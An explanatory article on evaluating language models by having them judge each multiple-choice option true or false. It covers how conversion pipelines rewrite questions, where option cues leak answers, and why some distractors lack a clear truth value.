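# Judging each answer option true or false instead of scoring multiple choice in language-model evaluation

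## What is per-option true/false verification, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In per-option true/false verification, each answer option in a multiple-choice question becomes a statement, and the language model marks every statement true or false instead of picking one answer. A short program then compares the marks with an answer key. Schools and examiners in medicine have long used this format to test people, under the name multiple true-false items.

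Per-option true/false verification is a variation on multiple choice, the most common kind of test in the field. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace multiple choice to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised for Kansas schools in 1914. Their paper, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recounts how the format spread once machines could score the answer sheets. By their count, 71% of the tasks that OpenAI reported for its model GPT-4 are multiple choice. Users rarely ask for anything like it. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, only about 7% of requests called for evaluating or comparing things. Multiple choice persists because answers are easy to mark and the marking leaves no room for dispute.

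### One question in four formats

A multiple-choice question has a stem, the part before the answers, and a list of options. For example, the stem "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" might have the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. The key, or correct answer, is B. The other three are distractors, wrong answers meant to look plausible to someone who does not know the right one. Under multiple-choice scoring, the model names one option and gets a point if it matches the key.

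The same question can take three other forms.

| Format | What the model returns | Correct response | What the grader does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick one | One letter | B | Compares the letter with the key |
| Select all that apply | Every correct letter | B | Compares the list with the key |
| True/false per option | One verdict for each option | False, True, False, False | Compares the row with the key |
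| Free answer | Its own words, with no options in view | Nitrogen | Decides whether the words mean the same as the reference answer |

In the true/false version, the model reads "Oxygen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere", then the same sentence about nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide, and judges each one true or false. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this per-option verification in *Beyond Multiple Choice* and ask the model to give its verdicts as a comma-separated list.

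Select-all-that-apply questions are closely related to per-option verification, since leaving a letter out amounts to calling that option false. But the grader cannot tell whether the model judged an omitted option false or overlooked it. When the model must give a verdict on every option, the grader can see if one is missing. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on select-all questions, and the best gave the complete correct list only 41.8% of the time. Models repeatedly misjudged how many options were correct, a difficulty that does not arise when the answer is always a single letter.

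### What a correct pick leaves unknown

Someone answering a multiple-choice question with one correct answer knows in advance that one of the options is right. They only have to choose the best option, which may be one they would have rejected if they had seen it alone.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested what models do when none of the options is correct. They took 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a standard question set for comparing models) with ten options per question, and deleted the correct option from each. They instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid and deducted a point for each wrong pick. GPT-5 had answered 98.3% of the intact questions correctly, but with the correct option deleted, it still chose one of the remaining options 11.6% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two figures were 96.7% and 20.7%.

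Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since the rates were 10.2% and 19.4% even on questions that each model had solved in every earlier run. Raising the penalty made almost no difference, but the wording of the instructions mattered. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% when the prompt also mentioned that every option might be wrong. Part of the failure therefore looks like a tendency to answer as if one of the options must be correct.

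The list of options also lets a model answer by elimination. A model that knows oxygen makes up about a fifth of the air, and that argon and carbon dioxide are scarce, can choose nitrogen without knowing anything about nitrogen. This is sound reasoning that teachers may be happy to reward, but the score does not distinguish it from knowing the answer.

To measure how much the options help, Liu and colleagues took SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that normally come without options, and added five wrong answers to each correct one. If a model can answer a share *p* of the questions without options and guesses blindly among the six options on the rest, its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/6. A model that knows 40% of the answers should therefore score 50%. The models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored well above what this formula predicts, so the options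 helped them by more than blind guessing would.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, once with the options visible while the model reasoned and once with the question alone. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options visible. Random guessing did not fully explain the gap. Nor did models working out a slightly wrong answer and then choosing the nearest option, which happened in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

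When a model's answer isn't among the options, the nearest option is sometimes wrong. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when some nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The keyed answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma3-27B calculated about 2.88 J/K for the gas alone, didn't find that among the options, and chose the nearest one, 3.2 J/K. The question also has a different flaw. Nine of its ten options end in "J/K" and the correct one is just 0, so a test-taker who knows no physics could spot the odd one out.

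### Answering without the question

That example comes from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025). To measure how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer, they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question in either training or testing. If a benchmark had its own training set, they used that. Otherwise, they trained the model on the options from a random half of the test questions and measured its accuracy on the other half.

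| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, partly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors for it. Going from four options to ten cut the chance that a blind guess is correct from 25% to 10%, yet the two MMLU rows show that the classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro. Distractors from a language model apparently differ from human-written answers in ways that a classifier can learn. One such difference is length. In an MMLU-Pro biology question, the correct option lists six cell components and is much longer than any other option.

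The classifier's 83% on TruthfulQA is on a revised version of the benchmark, where random guessing scores 50%. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Several of the wrong ones were often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could do well by avoiding similar answers. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, replaced this with a choice between two options of similar length and form.

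None of this proves that models rely on cues in the answer options in ordinary use. The classifier was trained specifically to find cues, and the same Qwen3-4B without that training reached only 23% on the options of MMLU-Pro. A model that can see the question also doesn't need the cues. Evans and colleagues found that nearly all the models they compared did better on the two-option version than on the old one, and took this as a sign that the extra options had not been helping. That inference is a little too strong, since guessing alone scores higher with two options than with five. The options-only figures are best read as a measure of how much the option lists reveal about the correct answers, not of how much any particular model's score came from those cues.

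A model that answers correctly without seeing the question doesn't always expose a fault in the test. Given the options oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide, a knowledgeable reader might well guess that the question asks which gas is most plentiful in air. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that models also infer questions from the options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark, when given only the options. The written reasoning of three other models on ARC showed some shallow tricks, but more often the model recalled facts, ruled out false options or reconstructed the question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and then picked correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though these traces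 passed several consistency checks.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of answering from the options alone, using an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Choosing the can because it is the only drink bypasses the question, but choosing it after inferring that the question is probably about recycling, because the other three do not degrade, uses much of the knowledge the question was written to test.

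Repairing option lists that give away the answer has proved difficult. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 questions from the official examination for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. Haiku scored below chance on the remaining 8,128. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, still got 51.5% right with the question hidden, against a chance rate of 25%. The options in that examination are complete legal propositions, and a strong model can recognise the one that reads like real law. In a second legal benchmark, the options only refer to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"), and they did not reveal the answers.

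This last finding matters for the true/false format because the format still presents the options. Per-option verification removes the instruction to choose exactly one option but leaves their wording unchanged, so an overlong option becomes an overlong statement, and a proposition that sounds like real law still does.

### Why deleting the options is no general cure

If the options cause the trouble, the simplest remedy is to drop them and let the model answer in its own words. This works for the question about the atmosphere, but many other questions need their options. Liu and colleagues used a language model to check 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and the 900 validation questions of MMMU, a college-level benchmark with images. Only 48.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of the MMMU questions still made sense and had a single definite answer without the options.

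Four kinds of question fail:

- Questions that refer to the list, such as "Which of the following statements are true?"
- Unfinished sentences that an option has to complete.
- Questions of opinion, such as those asking for the "best" choice.
- Questions with several right answers, of which the list happens to contain one.

The question "Which of these is a noble gas?" illustrates the last kind. Argon is the only correct answer on the list of gases. Without the list, helium and neon are also correct, but a grader with "argon" as its reference answer would mark them wrong.

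The share of questions kept depends on how strict the filter is. Raman and colleagues used simple text rules to remove stems that mention the options or break off mid-sentence, and kept 7,130 of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, about 59%. They then had to set aside more questions because their grading program could not check the answers. Chandak and colleagues had people judge whether each question was specific enough and had a unique answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and those that remained leaned towards science and engineering. Deletion therefore also changes the test's mix of subjects, with law, history and psychology shrinking the most.

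Free answers also need a grader that can recognize a correct answer in different wordings. "Nitrogen", "N₂" and "mostly nitrogen, about 78%" are all correct, but a plain text comparison would accept only the first. The usual solution, called answer matching, is to have a second language model check the answer against a reference, but the score can depend heavily on how strict that model is. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) gives an example from EgoSchema, a benchmark of questions about videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% when it picked from the options. When it answered freely, one grading model put its accuracy at 22.6% and another at 30.2%. When a model instead assigned each of those free answers to the closest option, the score rose to 73.9%, so most of the apparent drop came from the grading.

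### What the true/false format promises

Per-option verification is meant to keep the answer options without asking the model to choose among them. Where they can, Liu and colleagues rewrite a question as a free-response one with a number or keyword as its answer. They use true/false statements when the question depends on its options, as did about a fifth of their MMLU-Pro sample and half of EMMA, a visual reasoning benchmark in which they studied physics and chemistry questions. They deliberately used true/false statements for some of the chemistry questions because the answers are molecular structures in a text notation that a language model might misjudge.

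One intended advantage of true/false verification is that responses can be graded by rule. A few lines of code can check a response to the atmosphere question against the correct answer (False, True, False, False), at no cost and with the same result every time. In a check of 600 responses, Liu and colleagues' mixed procedure agreed with the correct judgement 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% when a language model graded everything. This modest gain reflects the whole procedure, not the true/false part alone.

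Per-option verification is also meant to preserve the contrast between close options. Good distractors reflect typical mistakes. Oxygen is on the list because people who think of air as the stuff we breathe tend to name it. A free-form answer of "nitrogen" doesn't show whether the model would also have accepted oxygen, but a true/false verdict on each option does. A model that marks both true has a confusion that multiple-choice scoring would hide whenever the model slightly favoured nitrogen.

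Knowing which wrong options a model favours seems useful. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed how 189 language models spread their preferences across the answer options of 31,554 questions. A statistical model that used which wrong options each language model favoured predicted unseen responses better than statistical models that used only whether answers were right or wrong.

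Another argument for the format is that judging single answers is logically a more demanding skill than picking one from a list. Chandak and colleagues point out that a perfect judge of single answers could also solve any pick-one question by testing each option and naming the one that passes. A perfect picker could not necessarily judge single answers, because it needs the assurance that a correct option is present. In practice, a model that recognises four statements as a converted multiple-choice question may still infer that exactly one is true and answer accordingly.

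Writers on testing use "discrimination" in two senses, which causes some confusion here. When Chandak and colleagues call multiple choice "discriminative", they mean that the model has to separate the right option from the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues mean the same thing when they describe their true/false rewriting as "preserving the discriminative intent" of the original question. A plainer name for this is "contrast between options". In educational testing, item discrimination is the degree to which a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Balepur and colleagues, in their paper tracing the history of the format, recommend estimating it for language models too.

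The atmosphere question offers a real contrast between nitrogen and oxygen, but if every model tested answers it correctly, its item discrimination is zero. Rewriting it as four statements keeps the contrast, since all four gases are still there, but only the models' results can show whether the rewritten question separates strong models from weak ones any better. Those results can also reveal a bad question. If weaker models do better on it than stronger ones, its item discrimination is negative, most likely because the question or its answer key contains an error.

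## How is a multiple-choice question turned into true/false statements?

The atmosphere question can easily be turned into four statements by hand, but a benchmark has thousands of questions, so researchers have a language model do the rewriting and then check its output for mistakes. Two groups describe their procedures in enough detail to copy. Liu and colleagues keep the original stem and list the statements underneath it. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, drop the stem and write one free-standing sentence for each option.

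### Deciding which questions need true/false statements

Liu and colleagues call their procedure ReVeL, short for "Rewrite and Verify by LLM" (large language model). It can rewrite a question in any of four forms, so the first step is to sort the questions.

A rule-based filter takes out the questions with numeric answers, such as 50 kg. A language model then reads each remaining question, together with its options and correct answer, and assigns it to one of three groups:

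- Keyword questions have one short, unambiguous answer, such as a name or a date.
- Open-answer questions have an objective answer that takes a phrase or a sentence to express.
- Per-option verification is for questions that depend on their list of options. A question that begins "Which of the following is a factor" belongs here.

Each form has its own rewriting prompt. For a numeric question, the rewriting model moves the unit into the question ("in kilowatts") so that the answer is just a number. For a keyword question, it lists every acceptable wording, so that "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke" both count. Simple rules can grade the numeric, keyword and true/false forms, so only open answers need a second model as judge.

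True/false statements are close to a last resort in this scheme, because many questions that make no sense without their options can be rewritten so that they do. One art question consists of the fragment "Goya created this work while" and four possible endings, including political exile in England and work as court painter to the king of Spain. The rewritten question is what professional position Goya held at the time. The rewriting model was given the answer and narrowed the question to fit it, since "professional position" rules out exile. A true/false version avoids this kind of hint because it keeps the original stem.

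Such rescues probably explain why about half of the MMLU-Pro sample failed Liu and colleagues' test for deleting the options, while only a fifth ended up as true/false statements. The shares varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | True/false per option | Number | Keyword | Open answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMMA (physics and chemistry) | 50.3% | 39.0% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.9% | 39.7% | 19.6% | 20.8% |
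| MMMU | 18.2% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 17.0% |
| MME-RealWorld (images of real-world scenes) | 12.6% | 3.3% | 55.7% | 28.4% |

EMMA's figure is high partly because it includes the molecular-structure questions that Liu and colleagues deliberately made true/false. The answers to those questions are in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of letters and symbols. One molecule can have several correct SMILES strings. For example, CCO and OCC both stand for ethanol, so a plain text comparison with one would reject the other.

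### The true/false rewrite

The prompt for the true/false form requires the rewriting model to copy the question stem word for word, add an instruction such as "Now, evaluate each of the following statements", list every option as a complete statement, and end with a request for a comma-separated list of True or False values. The model also writes out the new answer key.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows the view from the front of a car and asks for a prediction of the car's behaviour. The correct answer, option A of five, is that the car is steering to the right and driving fast. When each option is judged true or false, the answer key becomes True, False, False, False, False. Any ordinary multiple-choice question converts in this way to a one-true set, a set of statements of which exactly one is true.

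The options in the driving question were already full sentences, so the rewriting changed little. But option A makes two claims, one about steering and one about speed, and a model that misjudges only the speed will mark it false, just like a model that misjudges both. The answer key is also correct only if every option the question-setter did not choose is false as a statement, which is doubtful for questions that ask for the "best" answer.

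Liu and colleagues do not state how they score a partly correct list. Four correct verdicts out of five on the driving question could earn 0.8 points or nothing. In their appendix on the true/false questions, they count whole answers as incorrect, which suggests exact match, where a question counts only if every verdict is right. The scoring rule matters because models tend to mark too many statements true, as Liu and colleagues found. Their project page doesn't settle which rule they used. Their code would, but their abstract for the computer vision conference CVPR still lists its release as planned.

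### How accurately the rules grade

Liu and colleagues checked the grading on 600 responses from three models on the four benchmarks. ReVeL was 98.5% accurate, with about 9 errors, and the model judge was 97.3% accurate, with about 16. The difference is clearer in the rate of false positives (wrong responses accepted as correct), which was 0.3% for ReVeL and 2.0% for the model judge.

These figures are for the whole mixed procedure, and the results for each benchmark give little evidence that the true/false lists explain the difference. On EMMA, where half the questions were true/false, both graders were right every time. On MMLU-Pro, ReVeL made no errors and the model judge scored 95.8%. On MMMU, the model judge did better (97.3% against 96.0%) because ReVeL rejected 6.8% of the correct responses. The most likely cause is keyword lists that lacked a valid wording, since a third of MMMU's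 questions used such lists.

A grader is unlikely to misread a row of true/false marks. The greater risk is that the rewritten question or its answer key is wrong, which comparing graders cannot reveal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting and rewriting occasionally introduce errors.

### One free-standing sentence per option

Bondielli and colleagues used statements to test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence with the correct answer than to the sentences with wrong ones, and whether this agrees with the answer the model picks when asked the question. No model in their study marked a statement true or false, so their results don't show how well models would do at that. But their comparison required sentences that differ only in the answer, as a true/false test does.

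gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote the sentences for questions from ten datasets. If a question had a blank, the model filled it with each option in turn. Otherwise it turned the question into a statement ending with the option, so "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by the option. The model had to keep as much of the original wording as possible, write only affirmative sentences, and list them in the order of the options, one per line and without commentary.

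A program then splits the output into lines, removes the empty ones and counts the rest. If the count differs from the number of options, it discards the whole question. Most of the failures came from MMLU-Pro, and Bondielli and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty and its long lists of options. They kept 10,632 of its questions, a loss of about 12% if they started with the full test set of 12,032. The loss is unlikely to be random, because questions with many options give the model more chances to make a mistake. Across all ten datasets, 88,910 questions remained, with an average of 5.35 options each, which makes roughly 476,000 statements.

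Bondielli and colleagues also checked the content of a sample of 900 items. Two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2, compared each statement with the original question and option, and judged whether the statement gave exactly the same answer as the option. Each model judged that 99% did. The median statement was about one token (a word or part of a word) shorter than the question and option together. The mean difference was about nine tokens, which suggests that some long questions lost a good deal of text.

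Even if only one statement in a hundred is faulty, and faults occur independently, about 4% of four-option questions and nearly 10% of ten-option questions contain at least one faulty statement. Under exact match, a single faulty statement can invalidate the whole question.

The last check was whether each question's statements shared a sentence template, meaning that they had the same clause structure, tense and position of any negation, and differed only in the answer. If a true statement were built differently from the others, its structure would reveal that it was true. gpt-oss-120b judged that 95% of the questions passed. The writer and both judges are all OpenAI models, so they may miss the same flaws where a human reader would not.

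### Earlier converters

Researchers were converting questions into statements for textual inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a given sentence, long before anyone used such statements to test chatbots. Once a question and its answer are combined into one sentence, an inference system can check the answer against a source text. The organisers of an early textual inference competition had people write some of these sentences by hand, and rule-based converters go back to at least 2005.

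*Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) identifies 36 types of question in multiple-choice datasets and gives roughly four grammatical rules for each. The rules turn a question into a statement with a placeholder, which a program then replaces with each answer option. With the option "LA Rams", for example, "Which is the most successful team in the NFL?" becomes "LA Rams is the most successful team in the NFL". An advantage over asking a language model to write each sentence is that this method guarantees that all the statements for a question share a template.

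Rules don't handle the finer points of English well, however. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built a rule-based converter that produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". They then trained a neural network on sentences that crowd workers had written or corrected. It chose the right preposition in the Madonna sentence, and overall it matched a human's sentence word for word about half the time, which is respectable because most questions allow several good wordings. It had the most trouble with "which" questions, where the converter has to decide how much of a phrase like "which corporate sponsor" to keep and where to put it. More dangerously, it turned a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall into "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race", a fluent sentence that describes a different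 event.

Demszky and colleagues also tested the assumption that wrong options make false statements. Crowd workers read 2,000 statements from questions about films, half of them based on correct options, and used a plot summary to rate how likely each one was to be true. They rated more than 90% of the statements from correct options as more likely true than false, and about 80% of those from wrong options as not likely to be true. The remaining fifth is a reason to check wrong options before marking them False, although the workers had only a summary to judge from.

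Larger models later reduced the grammatical errors. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) gives the example "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?" The older rules replaced "who" with the proposed answer, which garbled the sentence, while Chen and colleagues' model put the answer at the end. They also had a model rewrite sentences from the source text so that each made sense alone, for instance by expanding "The series" to "The series The Good Place". Anyone who drops the stem of a multiple-choice question has to rewrite the options in the same way.

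An evaluation can also skip the rewriting. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), researchers kept each question unchanged and added after it "The answer of the question is", a proposed answer and an instruction to choose true or false. This fixed wording can't garble a fact, and it works well for short answers such as numbers. It is clumsy when the options are full sentences, and the statement can't be understood without the question.

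### The atmosphere question, converted both ways

ReVeL would probably not use per-option verification for the atmosphere question, since "nitrogen" is a clear keyword answer. If it did, the new version would contain the original question, "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", followed by an instruction to evaluate each statement, the four statements, and a request for a list of verdicts. Bondielli and colleagues' prompt would produce only four sentences.

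| Option | Statement below the original stem | Free-standing sentence | Key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen | Oxygen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. | The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is oxygen. | False |
| Nitrogen | Nitrogen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. | The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is nitrogen. | True |
| Argon | Argon makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. | The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is argon. | False |
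| Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. | The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is carbon dioxide. | False |

Showing the stem reveals that the statements are competing answers to one question. Each free-standing sentence can go in its own prompt, without that clue. The wording still implies that only one gas fits the description, which is harmless here, but the same pattern fails for other questions. For "Which of these is a noble gas?", it gives "The noble gas of these is argon", in which "these" refers to nothing. "Argon is a noble gas" is better, but to write it the model has to drop words that Bondielli and colleagues' prompt instructs it to keep.

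### Checks for a careful converter

Most of the failures above are easy to catch if someone looks for them. A program can do the first two checks below, and a language model can help with several of the others.

1. Match every statement to its option. Counting lines reveals a missing statement but not two statements in the wrong order. Searching each statement for the text of its option will find most swaps.
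2. Build the key from the original answer letter. ReVeL has the rewriting model write the key, which adds an avoidable chance of error.
3. Compare the meaning of each statement with its question and option. Look for missing qualifiers, an added "may" and changed verbs. A model might also "correct" a distractor that it recognises as false.
4. Check negative questions separately. "Which of these is not a noble gas?", with the options helium, neon and oxygen, should yield the true statement "Oxygen is not a noble gas". If the converter loses the "not", every mark in the key is wrong.
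5. Read the statements for each question side by side. The true one should not differ from the rest in grammar or level of detail any more than the original options did.
6. Look for words that point outside the statement, such as "the following", "this passage" or "it". They are acceptable only if the stem or passage stays in view.
7. Remove options that refer to other options. If "all of the above" is the correct answer, drop it and mark the other statements true. If "none of the above" is correct, drop it and mark them false.
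8. Flag options that make more than one claim. Splitting them gives more precise verdicts, but the original key shows only that a wrong option is wrong somewhere, so a person has to mark the parts.
9. Record which questions the process discards, by subject and number of options, since the losses can change what the benchmark covers.
10. Have someone who knows the subject judge a sample of the statements without seeing the key. A statement can be a faithful conversion of its option and still be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and a comparison with the original wording will not reveal that.

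## When does a converted statement have no clear truth value?

The key to a multiple-choice question records only which of the listed options is best, which isn't enough to judge each option true or false by itself. In its guidelines for question writers, the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2003) explains that the wrong options in a question with one best answer need only be less correct than the best one, while every option in a true/false question must be "absolutely true or false".

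Suppose each option is scored from 0 to 1 for how well it answers the question. A multiple-choice key is right if the keyed option has the highest score, whether the runner-up has 0.1 or 0.8. Converting the key to true/false labels also requires a cut-off that the best option passes and all the others fail. Some question stems set one in their wording. For example, "makes up most of Earth's atmosphere" means more than half, so nitrogen passes at 78% and oxygen fails at 21%. Many other stems don't set a cut-off, so two competent people may put it in different places.

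### Where the conversion goes wrong

Sometimes the converter drops the cut-off. If it shortens "Argon makes up most of Earth's atmosphere" to "Argon is a gas in Earth's atmosphere", the statement becomes true, and so do the matching ones about oxygen and carbon dioxide. The answer key still marks only the nitrogen statement as true, so a model that knows the composition of air is marked wrong on the other three. Bondielli and colleagues' rule of keeping the original wording guards against this.

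A distractor can also be true without answering the question. MITE's *Monthly Tip*, a teaching hospital's guide for doctors who write questions, counts accurate statements that don't fully answer the question among the best distractors. For example, the question "Why does the Moon always show the same face to Earth?" could have the distractor "The Moon has almost no atmosphere". The distractor is true on its own, but "The Moon always shows the same face to Earth because it has almost no atmosphere" is false, which matches the answer key. Liu and colleagues leave the original stem above the statements, but this only partly solves the problem because it leaves unclear whether the model should judge the sentence or the explanation.

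Other distractors are true or partly true even as answers. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found a logic question whose answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. Nitrogen and oxygen make up about 99% of dry air, so whether "Air consists of nitrogen and oxygen" is false depends on how strictly the reader treats the omission of argon.

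Questions that ask for the "best" or "most likely" answer require comparing the options. If "What is the most likely cause of a sudden cough in a healthy adult?" lists a cold, pneumonia and lung cancer, the pneumonia option could become "Pneumonia can cause a sudden cough", which is true, or "Of the three causes listed, pneumonia is the most likely", which is false. That comparison has a factual answer, but some comparisons don't. Balepur and colleagues reproduce a commonsense question that asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves, with the options relieved, accomplished and proud. The keyed answer is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" more plausible, so no rewording makes "Ash will feel proud" false. In the study the example comes from, raters preferred a distractor more than 20% of the time.

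Converting a negative stem can leave the key reversed. "Which of these is not a noble gas?" can become statements such as "Oxygen is not a noble gas", which keep the original key, or "Oxygen is a noble gas", which need the opposite key. Bondielli and colleagues' prompt makes a mismatch a little more likely by asking for "affirmative" statements. They mean sentences that aren't questions, but a model could take the word as an instruction to remove the "not". Washington University in St. Louis' *Writing Assessment Questions* calls questions such as "All of these are noble gases EXCEPT" true/false questions in disguise. With the right key, they convert unusually well because their writer already had to make sure that every other option is true.

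Adding "none of the above" to a question shows the difference between the best option and a true one. If the options for "Which is the most plentiful noble gas in the universe?" are neon, argon and krypton, the best answer is neon. If the list also includes "none of the above", that becomes the correct answer, because helium is more plentiful than any of them. Washington University in St. Louis points out that with this option, each of the others has to be compared with everything not on the list. A true/false statement has to meet the same standard, so "Neon is the most plentiful noble gas in the universe" is false, even though neon was the correct choice among the original three.

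If "none of the above" was the correct answer, removing it leaves a set in which every statement is false. Such sets are useful because a model can't do well on them by looking for the one true statement. Like Kim and Jung, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) found in *When All Options Are Wrong* that models tend not to reject every option, even in simple sums. When given two wrong answers to a sum, GPT-4o pointed out the problem or gave the correct answer only 7% of the time.

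Combined options cause a different error, in which true statements are labelled false. *MMLU-Pro+* (2024) adds options of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to MMLU-Pro questions. When X and Y are both correct, the combined option is the key, and choosing X alone is marked wrong. As separate statements, both are true, but a converter that labels only the key true will label them false. Options such as "I and II", which *SuperGPQA* (2025) builds from numbered statements, are better replaced by the statements themselves. If there are three statements and "I and II" is the key, I and II are labelled true and III false.

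The last group of faults lies in the wording of the claim:

| Fault | Unclear statement | Clearer statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague quantity | Argon is common in Earth's atmosphere. | Argon makes up more than 0.5% of dry air. |
| Rounded number | Nitrogen makes up 80% of dry air. | To the nearest ten per cent, nitrogen makes up 80% of dry air. |
| Fact that changes | China has the largest population of any country. | In 2015, China had the largest population of any country. |

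Some answers depend on a convention the question leaves out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question about metal fatigue in which the solver has to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. Gema and colleagues found similar gaps in MMLU, where the law and accounting questions assume US rules without mentioning them.

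### The questions most likely to get this format

An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by using true/false statements only for questions whose options are plainly right or wrong. ReVeL does something closer to the opposite, since Liu and colleagues' sorting prompt reserves per-option verification for questions that, without their options, "could be subjective or have many possible correct answers".

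The prompt groups questions with many possible answers together with subjective questions, but the two behave very differently when converted. Its example, "Which of the following is a factor…?", has many possible answers and suits true/false statements well, since a reader can usually decide whether each item is a factor. A subjective question stays subjective after conversion. Multiple choice requires one opinion about which summary is best, while the converted version requires a separate opinion on every summary and checks them all against a key.

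Liu and colleagues knew that such wordings cause problems. In a separate experiment that removed the answer options, they used a prompt to filter out questions containing "best" or "most likely" and negative questions containing NOT or EXCEPT. Their instructions for writing true/false versions include no similar check.

The sorting therefore concentrates the risk of a faulty key in the true/false part of the benchmark. Suppose 6% of a benchmark's questions have a disputable key and a fifth of its questions go to per-option verification. If all the disputable questions land in that fifth, 30% of it is faulty. The true figure is probably well below 30%, but the error rate for the whole benchmark is likely to be too low for its true/false part. Faulty keys also complicate Liu and colleagues' finding that models mark too many statements true, because some of those statements may be distractors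 that really are true.

### How often is a distractor defensible?

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. More than one option is correct in 1.54% of questions, no option is correct in 0.62%, and the answer key gives the wrong option in 1.42%. Most of the remaining errors are unclear questions. The experts found more than one correct option in 11 of the 100 law questions and 9 of the 100 formal logic questions, but they found no such questions in most subjects.

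These figures probably understate the problem for true/false use. The experts were looking for options that could serve as the answer. They had no reason to report a distractor that is true but clearly a worse answer, because multiple choice allows such distractors.

Longer option lists create more chances for a supposed distractor to be correct. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the lengthened lists in *MMLU-Pro* for distractors that might be correct, and human experts reviewed the results. They found and removed 2,266 distractors that were in fact correct. Gema and colleagues found that some mistakes from the original MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro.

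Recent audits report similar rates. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes a clean-up that removed 935 of the 15,675 questions in Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU, or 6.0%. The faults it lists include questions with more than one correct option, no correct option or missing context. The clean-up covered only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it would have missed any wrong answer in the key that all the models matched.

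In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) of the UK Health Security Agency reviewed 800 machine-written questions about British public health guidance. They judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a distractor was as good an answer as the key. They estimated the highest realistic score at about 97%, since a model faced with two equally good options picks the keyed one about half the time. When each option is judged separately, a model that correctly marks both true always disagrees with the key. If all the faulty questions had two equally good options, the highest score under exact match would be about 94.5%.

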